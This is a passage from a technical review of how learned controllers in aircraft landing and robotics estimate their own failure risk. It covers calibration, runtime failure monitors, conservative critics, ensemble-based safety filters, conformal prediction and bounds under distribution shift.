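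*How Safe Am I Given What I See?* (Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin, 2024) trains a classifier to estimate the chance that a simulated racing car, which steers from images, will still be on the track a set number of steps later. Before calibration, the classifier was overconfident in whichever outcome it favoured. After calibration, the average bound on its error was 0.022 at a nominal confidence of 95%, so a predicted failure chance of 1% could mean up to 3.2%. That may be accurate enough for deciding when to slow down, but not for showing a failure rate of 10⁻⁹.

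Calibration also depends on how common failures are in the data. Mao and colleagues resampled their training and test data so that half the cases were unsafe. If failures occur in one case in 1,000 in actual use, a 50% chance of failure calibrated on balanced data corresponds to only 0.1%. Here the uncorrected estimate is too high, which is safe, but it would be too low for a controller that failed more than half the time in some new condition.

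### A check borrowed from satellite navigation

Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) checks whether a satellite receiver's signals agree when it picks up more of them than it needs. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* adapts this check to runway corners. The software finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the four corners, calculates where the corners should then appear, and divides each remaining error by the network's σ. It flags the image if the sum of the squared ratios exceeds a threshold t.

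Four corners provide two spare coordinates, so the chance of a false alarm on an image is e^(−t/2) for a threshold t, if the spreads are right and the errors are independent. A threshold of 13.8 gives one false alarm per 1,000 images.

The network was accurate on familiar images. It trained on about 10,000 pictures from the LARD runway data set, and its average error on 1,261 others was 0.5 to 0.8 pixels, depending on the version. To test the check, the researchers imitated a mistake they had seen the network make, in which it placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. The check clearly separated these faulty cases from the normal ones, but the test used only this one artificial fault and familiar images. The check also weakens as the corner errors become more correlated.

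To correct the network's slight overconfidence, the researchers suggest raising the predicted spreads by about 20%. This has a large effect on the estimated probability of rare errors. If an error of six predicted standard deviations would be dangerous, the correction puts that error at only five standard deviations and raises its probability from 2 × 10⁻⁹ to 6 × 10⁻⁷, nearly 300 times higher. Also, 1,261 images are too few to show whether the bell curve is right that far out.

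Underestimating the spreads σ makes the consistency check more cautious. It inflates the total, so at a threshold of 13.8 the false-alarm rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.8%, and the check catches more real faults. Overestimating the spreads would make the error estimate more cautious but the check less sensitive, so an engineer can't make the whole system conservative just by biasing σ in one direction.

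### Predicting that a robot is about to fail

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) presents FIPER, a failure predictor that monitors robots trained on human demonstrations of tasks such as stacking blocks or pushing a chair. It needs at most a few dozen successful runs and no examples of failure.

One of FIPER's two scores measures how unfamiliar the camera image is. FIPER trains a network on images from successful runs to reproduce the outputs of another network, whose weights are random and fixed. The two networks' outputs should match on similar images and differ on others.

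The other score measures the policy's uncertainty about which actions to take. These policies can produce many different action sequences for the same image, so FIPER samples a batch and calculates its entropy, a measure of how scattered the actions are. Variance would be misleading because it can be high even when every plan is fine. If a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, for example, its sampled actions form two tight clusters, which have high variance but low entropy.

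FIPER adds up each of its two scores over a short window of recent steps and raises an alarm when both sums exceed their thresholds. Römer and colleagues tested it on three simulated and two real tasks, in ordinary conditions and in altered ones, such as with blocks of a different size. They tried several ways of setting the thresholds.

| Alarm when | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes left alone |
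| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both scores are high | Set separately for each moment | 92% | 65% |
| Both scores are high | Band around the typical run | 72% | 84% |
| Both scores are high | Constant | 59% | 87% |
| Either score is high | Constant | 93% | 43% |
| Either score is high | Band around the typical run | 98% | 18% |

If one attempt in ten fails, 0.8% of all attempts fail without an alarm from FIPER, and FIPER interrupts 31.5% of all attempts that would have succeeded (top row). It caught failures on average 30% of the way through the time allowed. The window length and threshold type were chosen because they scored best on these same five tasks, so results on a new task would probably be somewhat worse.

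The researchers also prove a limit on false alarms, but only for successful runs in familiar conditions. The proof doesn't bound the share of failures caught, and it doesn't cover the thresholds behind the 92%. The thresholds it does cover caught 59% or 72% of failures. Guaranteeing a catch rate would have required examples of failures, which FIPER is meant to do without.

### Why confidence can stay high far from the data

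Training fits a network's outputs only to the examples in the training data. On other inputs, the network outputs whatever the fitted function gives, and this applies to σ or a failure score as much as to the answer itself. A network may have learned to output a large σ for blurred runways, but if the data contained no deserts, nothing in training made it do so for deserts.

Classifiers can also become more confident as inputs become less familiar. Many convert a raw score z to a probability with 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). In the common networks built from piecewise-linear units, z changes linearly once an input moves far enough from the data in a given direction. If z is 5 near the edge of the data, the estimated chance of error is 0.7%. Further out, z may reach 10, which lowers the estimate to 0.005%.

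Ensembles help only if their members extrapolate differently. The members usually share their training data and design and differ only in their random starting weights. Disagreement among them shows that the data did not determine the answer, but they can also agree on a wrong answer because they share a design.

A world model can make an unfamiliar situation look familiar. It is a network that predicts what a robot's sensors would show after a given action, so software can evaluate actions before the robot takes them. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car that must stay out of two forbidden areas. For one of the areas, the training images never showed the car entering. When the world model predicted the result of driving into that area, it showed the car jumping to a safe spot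 elsewhere. The predicted scene looked familiar, so a detector that examined only the scene would have missed the error.

### A critic trained to overestimate failure

Instead of hoping that a score rises on unfamiliar inputs, developers can train the estimator to err on the high side. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, tried this for robots that learn by trial and error. Their critic is a network Q(s, a) that estimates the probability of an eventual catastrophic failure if the robot takes action a in situation s. Ordinary training moves Q towards a target based on what happened next: 1 after a failure, and otherwise the critic's own discounted estimate for the next situation. Their version minimises

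c · (average Q over recorded actions − average Q over the policy's actions) + ½ · average (Q − target)².

Both averages in the first part use recorded situations. Minimising this part raises the estimate for actions the current policy would choose and lowers the estimate for actions already in the records. The constant c sets the strength of this effect.

A simple case shows how large the effect is. If Q is a lookup table and the targets are fixed, setting the derivative to zero gives

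Q = target + c · (π/β − 1),

where π is how often the policy picks the action in that situation and β is how often the records contain it. Suppose the records contain action A 80% of the time and action B 20%, the policy now picks each half the time, and c is 0.5, the researchers' setting. The estimate for B rises by 0.75. The estimate for A falls by 0.19, so an action with a true failure probability of 25% would appear to have one of 6%. The average over the policy's choices rises by 0.28, and the algebra ensures that this average never falls. The critic is therefore pessimistic about the policy as a whole but can be optimistic about a single action.

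The extra pessimism also applies only in situations that the robot has recorded. It raises the estimated probability of failure for an untried action on a familiar runway, but not for actions in a desert that appears nowhere in the records.

During training, the robot samples an action from its policy and carries it out only if Q is below a threshold. Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that after each update of the policy, with probability at least 1 − ω,

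failure probability ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1 − γ)².

The terms are:

- χ is the failure limit that the developer sets.
- ζ is the error from estimating the previous policy's failure rate from a finite number of runs. It shrinks with more runs and grows as ω gets smaller.
- Δ is the critic's average overestimate, measured on how much worse the new policy's actions are than the old policy's.
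- γ is the discount factor, slightly below 1, which gives later events less weight.
- δ limits how much the policy may change in one update.
- ε is the largest average change in failure risk, over all situations, that the new policy could cause.

If Δ is large enough, it cancels the last term and the failure probability stays below χ. But the researchers used γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, which makes the last term about 1,400·ε. The only limit on ε known before the update is 2, so Δ would have to exceed 28, which is impossible because an estimate of a probability can be too high by at most 1. The theorem could still give a useful bound if ε were tiny, but ε can't be calculated before the update, and measuring Δ requires the true failure probabilities that the critic is supposed to estimate.

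The evidence for the method is therefore mostly experimental. In simulated navigation, pushing and walking tasks, the method cut catastrophic failures during training by up to half compared with earlier methods. Another method, which used an ensemble of 20 critics, also got close to zero failures, but later in training.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues still saw "quite a few failures" with the limit χ set to zero. They attribute these to the critic's large errors early in training, and acknowledge that the guarantee does not hold during that period. The critic learns to predict failure from examples of it, so a robot that starts without data has to fail some of the time for the critic to learn. Also, if the estimates for all 100 sampled actions exceed the threshold, the robot still carries out the action with the lowest estimate.

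### Treating disagreement as failure

UNISafe, a method by Seo and colleagues, uses an ensemble to find where a world model's predictions are unreliable and steers the robot away from those situations.

The method starts with a world model trained on recorded runs, some of which ended in failure. The model compresses camera images into a list of numbers z and predicts the next z from the current one and an action. A classifier gives each z a safety margin, which is negative for failures such as a toppled block.

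Next, five to ten smaller networks learn to predict the same next z, each with its own spread. UNISafe calculates the entropy of their combined prediction and subtracts the average entropy of their individual predictions. The difference, d, is zero if every network predicts the same wide spread, as for a randomly bouncing object, and large if the networks make narrow predictions in different places. Because d depends on the action as well as the scene, it can be large even when the predicted scene looks normal, as the scene did when the imagined car jumped to safety.

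The third step uses held-out familiar runs to set a threshold t for d. It chooses t by conformal prediction, which keeps an error rate bounded if new runs resemble the held-out ones. Any imagined step with d above t counts as a failure, even if the predicted scene looks safe.

Finally, UNISafe learns a value function V, which estimates the smallest margin the robot will have from now on if it does its best to stay safe:

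V(now) = min { margin now, best V reachable in one step }.

Suppose the current margin is 0.5, braking leads to a V of 0.2, and continuing leads to a V of −0.1. The current V is then 0.2, since the robot can still brake. If the task policy proposes to continue, UNISafe brakes instead because the value of continuing is negative. A component like this, which checks and replaces proposed actions, is called a safety filter. It acts before the robot reaches the uncertain region, while a plain detector may give its warning when no safe action remains.

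Seo and colleagues first tested UNISafe on a simulated car whose training data contained no failures. UNISafe correctly classified 95% of the unsafe states and 93% of the safe ones. When they raised the threshold by 0.3, it correctly classified only 43% of the unsafe states.

The raised threshold would still have satisfied the method's guarantee that at least a chosen share of familiar runs will stay almost entirely below the threshold, as would any higher threshold. The guarantee ensures that the filter recognises familiar transitions, but not that it detects unfamiliar ones. The 95% was measured on one simulated car.

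In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. The table gives some of the results from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time | Actions replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| World model without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with total variance instead of d | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

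UNISafe halved the failures compared with no filter, but it replaced more than a third of the policy's actions. The variant in the bottom row, which doesn't separate missing knowledge from chance variation, had slightly fewer failures but finished the job far less often. Seo and colleagues also tried CQL and COMBO, two training methods that use pessimistic penalties without measuring disagreement. The robot failed 33% of the time with CQL and 41% with COMBO, which suggests that general pessimism does little unless the estimator identifies where to apply it.

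In replays of 50 runs in which a real robot had knocked over a Jenga tower, UNISafe also prevented more of the collapses than the filter without uncertainty. The paper doesn't claim a guarantee for the whole system. UNISafe assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no unknown disturbance occurs. It also measures disagreement among an ensemble of networks separate from the world model, so the disagreement can be low even when the world model's prediction is wrong.

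### Ensembles that agree on the wrong answer

A disturbance that the cameras can't detect can break that assumption. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. UNISafe's disagreement score stayed below its threshold until the car hit an obstacle, and it was no higher inside the zone than outside.

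The scene and the steering command were familiar, and only their consequence had changed. Every network in the ensemble had learned the old consequence, so they all predicted it. A larger ensemble trained on the same data would presumably have made the same prediction. Another filter, ACoFi, compares successive safety estimates. It also failed to react in time, because its estimates came from the same wrong model and were therefore consistent.

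Cao and Bansal's filter instead measures, at each step, the distance between the z that the world model predicted and the z calculated from the new image. It uses recent errors to set a radius around the next prediction, finds the state with the lowest V within that radius, and evaluates the proposed action by that value. When the car entered the slippery zone, the errors rose sharply, the radius grew, and the filter steered the car away in time.

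Their theorem bounds how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With the settings from their simulated robot arm, at least 95% of runs that resemble the calibration runs will have errors outside the radius on no more than

20% + 10% + 17/T

of their T steps. For a run of 100 steps, that is 47%. Even in a very long run, the radius may be too small 30% of the time, and the theorem doesn't say when. The dangerous steps could be among them. Nor does it bound the failure probability, because the search relies on a learned V that may itself be wrong, and it may not find the lowest value within the radius. The filter's own recovery actions can also make a run unlike the calibration runs.

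The experiments are more encouraging. On a simulated arm that had to place a globe on a shelf without tipping over a vase, the method had the fewest failures when the world model had only its ordinary errors. When Cao and Bansal changed the timing or delayed the camera images, UNISafe had fewer failures, but often because the arm stalled and never finished. The error-based filter completed more tasks.

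When a real robot arm tossed a tomato into a bin, the delayed images caused problems for every rival filter. The best of them rescued half as many failing runs as the new method. UNISafe's disagreement score responded when the arm jerked the tomato forcefully, because that motion was unlike its training data, but it did not detect that a familiar-looking scene was out of date.

A filter that relies on observed errors can respond only after at least one prediction has gone wrong. A car approaching an obstacle may still have time to respond, but an aircraft that receives one badly wrong position estimate just above the runway may not.

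### A filter that tightens when the policy is unsure

*Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (Borquez and Fisac, 2026) uses a learned score to decide how strict a safety filter should be. The test case is a simulated small-scale racing car that steers using laser range measurements. The filter monitors the clearance to the track boundary that the car would have if it made its best emergency stop, and limits the share of that clearance that each step can use up. The strict setting allows 8%, so a car with 1 metre of clearance must still have at least 0.92 metres after the next step. The permissive setting allows 55%.

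The confidence score comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses the range measurements and tries to reconstruct them. A poor reconstruction suggests an unfamiliar scene, and the filter becomes stricter. Borquez and Fisac trained the policy on tracks with gentle left-hand corners and tested it on three tracks with sharper corners, some to the right. Each version drove 60 laps with the tyre grip assumed in the filter, and 60 more with much less grip but the filter's assumption unchanged.

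| Filter | Crashes, normal grip | Lap time, normal grip | Crashes, low grip | Lap time, low grip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45 | 23.6 s | 60 | none finished |
| Always strict | 0 | 31.4 s | 0 | 31.3 s |
| Always permissive | 0 | 30.4 s | 10 | 31.9 s |
| Set by confidence | 0 | 30.2 s | 0 | 30.8 s |

On the slippery track, the permissive filter crashed in 10 of 60 laps and the confidence-modulated one in none. But the autoencoder can't detect friction. Its confidence score dropped at the sharp corners because their shape was unfamiliar, and those happened to be the corners where low grip was dangerous. On an icy, gentle left-hand bend, the score would probably have stayed high and the filter permissive. The slippery zone in Cao and Bansal's experiment was a hazard of that kind.

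The strict filter also had no crashes, so the score improved on simple caution only by half a second per lap. With no crashes in 60 laps, the 95% upper bound on the crash probability is still 4.9% per lap, assuming the laps are independent.

With normal grip, every setting of the design's filter satisfies the same safety proof, so a wrong confidence score can slow the vehicle but can't cause a crash. Engineers can use a learned score freely if it only affects the choice among actions they have already shown to be safe. When grip drops, the proof no longer applies, and safety depends on whether low confidence coincides with danger.

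### What a value below 1 would require

Setting g to 1 follows the certification practice of assuming the worst where nobody has data. Its advantage is that it can't underestimate the risk on missed unfamiliar inputs and needs no evidence about how the controller behaves on them. None of the learned estimates has a comparable guarantee. FIPER and UNISafe guarantee few false alarms on familiar inputs, the critic's theorem depends on quantities that nobody can measure, and Cao and Bansal bound prediction errors.

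When g is set to its worst-case value of 1, u·m alone must stay below the permitted failure rate. If 1% of landings are unfamiliar and the monitor misses a tenth of them, those landings contribute 10⁻³ to the estimated failure probability per landing, which is too high for any airliner to operate. It is therefore very tempting to use a smaller g.

Suppose a developer claims that the learned score has brought g down to 0.001. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 missed unfamiliar landings without a failure. Missed unfamiliar landings make up one landing in 1,000, so the developer needs about 3 million landings in ordinary service to collect them. Measuring g in service therefore saves no testing, because 3 million landings without any failure would already bound the failure probability of the whole system at 10⁻⁶, which equals u·m·g.

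Developers can save landings by seeking out or simulating unfamiliar conditions. The resulting bound is valid for the conditions they include, such as deserts or cracked lenses, if the test cases represent those conditions well. Those conditions then count as familiar, and their failure rate goes into p. For conditions that nobody listed, a value of g below 1 depends on the assumption that the score behaves as it did in the tests, which was false in the slippery zone.

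Using a learned score as an additional monitor is better supported. Developers can measure how much it reduces m for each listed condition, count its false alarms in a, and leave g at 1 for whatever it still misses. The estimate then includes only measured detections. The score may still prevent accidents in unlisted conditions, but the estimate assumes that it prevents none there.

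## Assumptions under which an upper bound is guaranteed

None of the learned estimates in the previous section guarantees anything about missed unfamiliar landings. Better networks or more test data of the same kind can't change that, because data alone can't justify a failure probability below 1 for an input they don't contain.

### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose a developer has records of a million landings, none at a desert runway, and wants to bound the probability that the controller fails on a particular desert approach. The records are consistent with the network placing the runway corners correctly in the desert image, and also with it misplacing them and the aircraft crashing. Everything the developer can examine is the same in both cases, including the network's weights, its output for the desert image and any uncertainty score calculated from that output.

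A method for computing the bound can use only the records and the network, so it returns the same number in both worlds. The only valid upper bound in world B is 1, so a method that is valid in both worlds must also return 1 in world A, where the controller is perfectly safe. Requiring only 95% confidence hardly helps, because the method must still return 1 for at least 95% of the data sets that world B could produce, and world A produces the same data sets equally often.

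Every guaranteed bound below 1 depends on some claim that excludes world B. It is reasonable to call world B far-fetched because white paint on asphalt looks much the same in Arizona as in Florida, but that claim about runways doesn't come from the test records. The impossibility results on learning to detect unfamiliar inputs have a similar structure.

Strictly speaking, the argument also applies to familiar runways, since a camera hardly ever records exactly the same image twice. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the formal version for methods that predict a range of values. If such a method must be reliable at every individual input, whatever the data's distribution, its ranges have infinite average length at almost every input when inputs vary continuously. Without strong assumptions about individual inputs,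 a guarantee can hold only on average over many of them.

### The conformal threshold

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, gives an average guarantee of this kind. It assumes exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration cases and the new case does not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one unchanging source satisfy this assumption.

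Suppose a safety filter gives each proposed action a danger score and refuses the action if the score reaches a threshold τ. Call an action a hazard if it would lead to a failure. The developer collects n hazards that played no part in training, records their scores, and sets τ to the k-th smallest. If a new hazard is exchangeable with the n old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. It falls below τ only if it takes one of the k lowest places, so

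P(the filter accepts a new hazard) ≤ k/(n + 1).

To keep this at or below a chosen level δ, the developer takes the largest whole number k that does not exceed δ(n + 1). Since k must be at least 1, n must be at least 1/δ − 1. A level of 2% therefore requires at least 49 hazards. With 49, the threshold is the lowest score, and a fiftieth hazard has a 1 in 50 chance of scoring lower. With 48, the filter would have to refuse everything to guarantee 2%.

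The proven limit on missed hazards is the same even if the filter's score is poor, though a poor score usually makes the filter refuse more safe actions. The choice of calibration cases matters more. A threshold set on hazards limits misses, but UNISafe set its threshold on familiar runs, so it limited false alarms instead.

The 2% is an average over calibration sets as well as new hazards. A developer has only one calibration set, whose hazards may have unusually high scores. According to *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), the miss rate for a single calibration set follows a Beta distribution if the scores are continuous and independent. With 49 hazards, the probability that the filter's true miss rate exceeds x is (1 − x)⁴⁹. About 37% of calibration sets therefore produce a filter that misses more than 2%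 of hazards, and 5% produce one that misses more than 5.9%.

To be 95% confident that a particular filter misses at most 2% of hazards, the developer needs to test it on 149 hazards, the same number required by the zero-failure bound. In *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, Lin and Bansal (2023) prove that this connection is general. The common form of conformal prediction, which uses held-out data, reduces to an older method of checking designs on random samples, and its confidence is calculated from the same binomial sum that bounds a failure rate after k failures.

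Averaging over new cases can hide a group with a high failure rate. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but for none under 25. Likewise, if desert approaches account for 2% of all hazards, a filter could miss them all and still meet its 2% limit.

One remedy is to set a stricter overall limit. If the filter misses at most a share δ·s of all hazards, it misses at most a share δ of the hazards in any group that makes up at least a share s of the total. Guaranteeing a 2% limit within every group that makes up at least 1% of hazards therefore requires an overall limit of 0.02% and 4,999 calibration hazards. Barber and colleagues prove, for prediction ranges, that no method can do substantially better without further assumptions. A developer who can list the groups in advance can instead calibrate the filter separately for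 each one, with 49 hazards per group.

If a landing contains a hazard with probability h, and the probability of missing a hazard is at most δ, missed hazards contribute at most h·δ to the failure probability. With h at one in a thousand, an overall limit of 10⁻⁹ requires a δ of 10⁻⁶ and nearly a million calibration hazards.

### A warning for test pilots

Test pilots fly manoeuvres in aircraft whose handling nobody fully knows yet. Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, designed a monitor that tells the pilot when to abort. In their test manoeuvre, the pilot applies rudder one way and then the other, for a second each. A flight becomes unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches half the acceleration of gravity, and the monitor must warn the pilot at least a quarter of a second before that.

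The researchers simulated the manoeuvre with randomly chosen aircraft parameters until they had 50 unsafe flights. A linear model predicts the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead from its three latest measurements. The score compares the predicted state's distance to the nearest unsafe example with its distance to the nearest safe one. With 50 unsafe flights, the miss rate can be as low as 1/51, just under 2%.

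They repeated the procedure with ten calibration sets and tested it on 500 further flights at various target miss rates. The share of unsafe flights without a timely warning stayed below the target. But the test flights came from the same simulator and parameter range as the calibration flights, so exchangeability held by design. The experiment confirms the mathematics and shows that the score is useful, but it can't show that a real aircraft belongs to the simulated population.

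Even if it does, the guarantee holds only on average across aircraft. In the simulation, an aircraft with given parameters responds to the same manoeuvre in the same way each time, so if the monitor misses the danger on one flight, it will miss it again whenever the pilot repeats the manoeuvre in that aircraft. A pilot assigned to one prototype therefore can't assume a 2% miss rate for it.

### Safe actions refused at the same guarantee

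Two filters with the same limit on missed hazards can differ greatly in how many safe actions they refuse. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) studies this for filters that take a latent as input, which is the list of numbers a network compresses a camera image into.

The theorem applies the conformal threshold to actions proposed in recoverable states, from which a fixed backup controller can still avoid failure. If the hazards are exchangeable and the developer fixed the network and the score before calibration, the filter accepts a hazard with probability at most δ. If, in addition, the backup always keeps the system recoverable, the probability that the system leaves the recoverable states in one step is also at most δ. These bounds apply to a single action. With δ = 2%, they add up to 120% over a run of 60 actions,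 so the theorem gives no useful bound for the run unless hazards are rare.

If a safe scene and a dangerous one have the same latent, any filter that reads only the latent must either allow an action in both or refuse it in both. Exact matches almost never occur in real data, so Mootz and colleagues group similar latents and actions into cells. They define the overlap as the share of safe examples whose cell also contains a dangerous one.

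For example, suppose 600 safe examples lie in a cell without hazards, 390 share a cell with one hazard, and 10 share a cell with 199 hazards. The overlap is 40%. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse both mixed cells to avoid accepting any recorded hazard, so it refuses 40% of the safe examples. Mootz and colleagues prove that the overlap is always the smallest share of safe examples such a filter can refuse.

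One experiment compared three designs on a simulated ball that moves through a U-shaped maze. A randomly placed block is visible to the camera but doesn't affect the ball's measured position or speed. When the filter refuses an action, the ball brakes. Calibration used one hazard from each of 598 runs, which put the threshold at the eleventh-lowest score.

| Design | Overlap | Hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused |
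| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier added to an unchanged world model | 96–97% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 94–96% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
| Separate image encoder trained only on safety labels | 44–46% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

All three filters accepted about 2% of hazards, as designed, but the one with the separate encoder refused about half as many safe actions as each of the others. The calibrated filters refuse a smaller share of safe actions than the overlap because their classifiers can distinguish examples within a cell. The overlap also depends on cell size. For the separate encoder, it fell from about 53% with 50 groups of latents to 37% with 200, so it is more useful for comparing designs than as an absolute figure.

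The first design met the overall limit on average, but the block column shows that it accepted 15% of the hazards the block caused. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, its filter always made the same decision for both scenes. The network had discarded the block, even though the camera image included it.

A planner that proposed its own actions reached 72% of reachable goals without a filter, but 48% of its runs ended in a collision. With the filters, in the order of the table, it reached 39%, 32% and 72% of those goals. With the separate encoder, 7% of runs ended in a collision. Calibration used random actions, which a planner's proposals may not resemble, so the theorem doesn't yet cover the planner.

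Stricter limits on missed hazards lead to more refusals of safe actions. At a limit of 0.2%, the three designs refused 67%, 64% and 28% of safe actions. These refusals are part of the false-alarm rate a in the inequality, and each one adds the risk of the fallback.

### When service differs from calibration by a limited amount

Service conditions rarely match calibration conditions exactly. Instead of assuming exchangeability, a developer can assume a limit on how much the two differ, and the two bounds that compared a simulator with reality then apply. If failure has probability at most p in calibration, its probability in service is at most p + d. Here d is the total variation distance, the largest difference in any event's probability between calibration and service. If no event is more than C times as likely in service as in calibration (a density ratio of at most C), the probability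 of failure in service is also at most C·p. The two bounds can differ greatly for rare failures. If p is 10⁻⁶, a distance of 0.01 gives a bound of about 10⁻², while a ratio of 10 gives 10⁻⁵.

The ratio is unbounded if service includes inputs that calibration never produces. Suppose 1% of landings in service are at desert runways and none in the calibration source are. Then no finite C satisfies 0.01 ≤ C·0. The total variation distance d stays finite, but if the other inputs keep their old proportions, d equals the frequency u of the new inputs. The bound becomes p + u, which counts every desert landing as a failure.

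In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained teams of robots with a safety filter and then removed the filter. They prove, for robots with simple dynamics, that the collision probability at each step is at most C times a quantity measured on the training states. But the filter had kept almost all near-collisions out of the recorded runs, so C for those runs could be very large. In a simulation with more realistic dynamics, teams trained only on recorded runs and tested without the filter collided in 8% of episodes with three robots and 100% with sixteen. Adding artificial near-collision states to the training reduced those rates to 0% and 7%.

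The bounds p + d and C·p hold only if the limit covers outcomes as well as inputs. In the slippery zone described in the previous section, comparing only the images would have suggested that d was zero.

Weighted conformal prediction corrects for a known change in how often each input occurs, provided the distribution of outcomes for a given input stays the same. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) weight each calibration case by the density of its input in service divided by its density in calibration. They tested this on measurements of aerofoil noise, aiming for 90% of outcomes to fall within the predicted ranges. Ordinary conformal prediction achieved 90.2% on unchanged data but only 82.2% after they altered the mix of test cases. Weighting by the exact density ratios, which they knew because they had created the shift, raised this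 to 90.8%.

Weighting also reduces the effective number of calibration cases, which is roughly (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights). Suppose 10 of 1,000 calibration hazards come from deserts, but half of the hazards in service will. Each desert hazard gets a weight of 50 and each of the others about 0.5, so the effective number is about 40. The method also reserves a share of the total weight for the new case, which is 50/1,050, or 4.8%, for a desert hazard. Since that exceeds 2%, the filter has to refuse every desert action to guarantee a 2% miss rate.

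If nobody knows the density ratio, fixed weights can still limit the damage. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, let the developer give old records less weight without looking at their contents. For independent records, they prove that the error rate exceeds its target by at most

2·(w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ) / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ),

where wᵢ is the weight of record i and dᵢ is the total variation distance between its source and the new case's. On Australian electricity data, their weighted method kept roughly to its 90% target during a period when ordinary conformal prediction fell far below it.

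Discounting old records also limits how strict the guarantee can be. If each record counts 1% less than the next newer one, the weights never add up to more than 99, however long the log becomes. The method then cannot guarantee an error rate below 1% unless it refuses everything, and aviation would need far lower rates.

Distributionally robust methods guard against any distribution shift up to a stated size. For planning under a total variation distance of at most r, *When Environments Shift* (2026) subtracts r from the guaranteed coverage. To guarantee a 2% bound despite a distance of 1%, the developer calibrates at 1%, which takes 99 hazards. If the distance could be 2% or more, the filter has to refuse everything. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) widens the range of predicted trajectories and overrides the controller if the worst one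 would break a safety rule.

A defensible limit on total variation distance is hard to find. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls it impractical to estimate the distance without knowing the two densities, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) calls this difficulty, which is worse with many dimensions, the main obstacle to using these methods in practice. Barber and colleagues' bound eases the problem somewhat because it holds if the distances compare only prediction errors, which are single numbers, instead of whole images. A change in scenery that doesn't affect the network's errors then doesn't increase these distances. But measuring errors in service requires the true answers, and the cases with known answers may not include a rare kind of failure.

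### When to use the fallback

A developer who knows how often each input occurs in both settings can also calculate when to hand over to the fallback. Suppose the controller's average failure probability in calibration is at most p, but nobody knows which inputs cause the failures. The fallback fails with probability r on any input. The software uses the controller on input x with probability π(x), and the developer wants the π that minimizes the worst-case failure probability (the minimax solution).

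Let P₀(x) and P₁(x) be the probabilities of input x in calibration and in service. The failures do the most damage if they all occur at the input where π(x)·P₁(x)/P₀(x) is largest. If λ is that largest value, the controller contributes at most λ·p to the failure probability. To use the fallback as little as possible for a given λ, the software should follow

π(x) = min{1, λ·P₀(x)/P₁(x)}.

The total is then at most λ·p plus r times the share of landings sent to the fallback, and the developer picks the λ that makes this smallest. At λ = 1, the share sent to the fallback equals the total variation distance d, so the bound is p + r·d. This improves on p + d because the software hands the excess unusual landings to the fallback, so they need not all be counted as failures.

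Suppose deserts make up 0.1% of calibration landings and 1% of landings in service, and the fallback fails once in 100 uses. If p is 10⁻⁴, the failure probability in deserts could be as high as 10⁻⁴/0.001, or 10%, which is worse than the fallback. The best λ is close to 1, and the bound is 1.9 × 10⁻⁴. If p is 10⁻⁶, the failure probability in deserts is at most 0.1%, so the software should always use the controller, which gives a bound of 10⁻⁵. Better evidence about the controller justifies using it in less familiar conditions, as long as calibration included them.

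For an input that calibration never produces, the rule gives π(x) = 0, so the fallback always takes over. But for p = 10⁻⁴, the rule uses the controller on one desert landing in ten, chosen at random. This is optimal only because failures are too limited to affect every input at once, and it would be hard to explain to an accident investigator. Sending every desert landing to the fallback raises the bound only slightly, to 2.0 × 10⁻⁴.

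How the inputs are described also matters. If the description includes the date, every landing in service counts as new, so the controller is never used. The calculation assumes that using the controller now doesn't change which inputs come next, which is untrue of consecutive images on one approach.

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, obtain a bound of the same form without knowing the two distributions. Their method's guaranteed loss exceeds that of ordinary prediction by the penalty for abstaining times the distance between the distributions. The method needs a set of unlabelled test inputs as well as the training data, so it suits sorting a batch of stored images better than landing an aircraft, where the controller has to act on each image as it arrives.

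### How far a measurement reaches

Smoothness assumptions allow a bound to extend to inputs that never appeared in the data. They require that the quantity of interest can't change too fast. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if it changes by at most L for each unit of distance between inputs. If a measured safety margin at x₀ is m₀, with a measurement error of at most E, then

true margin at x ≥ m₀ − E − L·(distance from x₀ to x).

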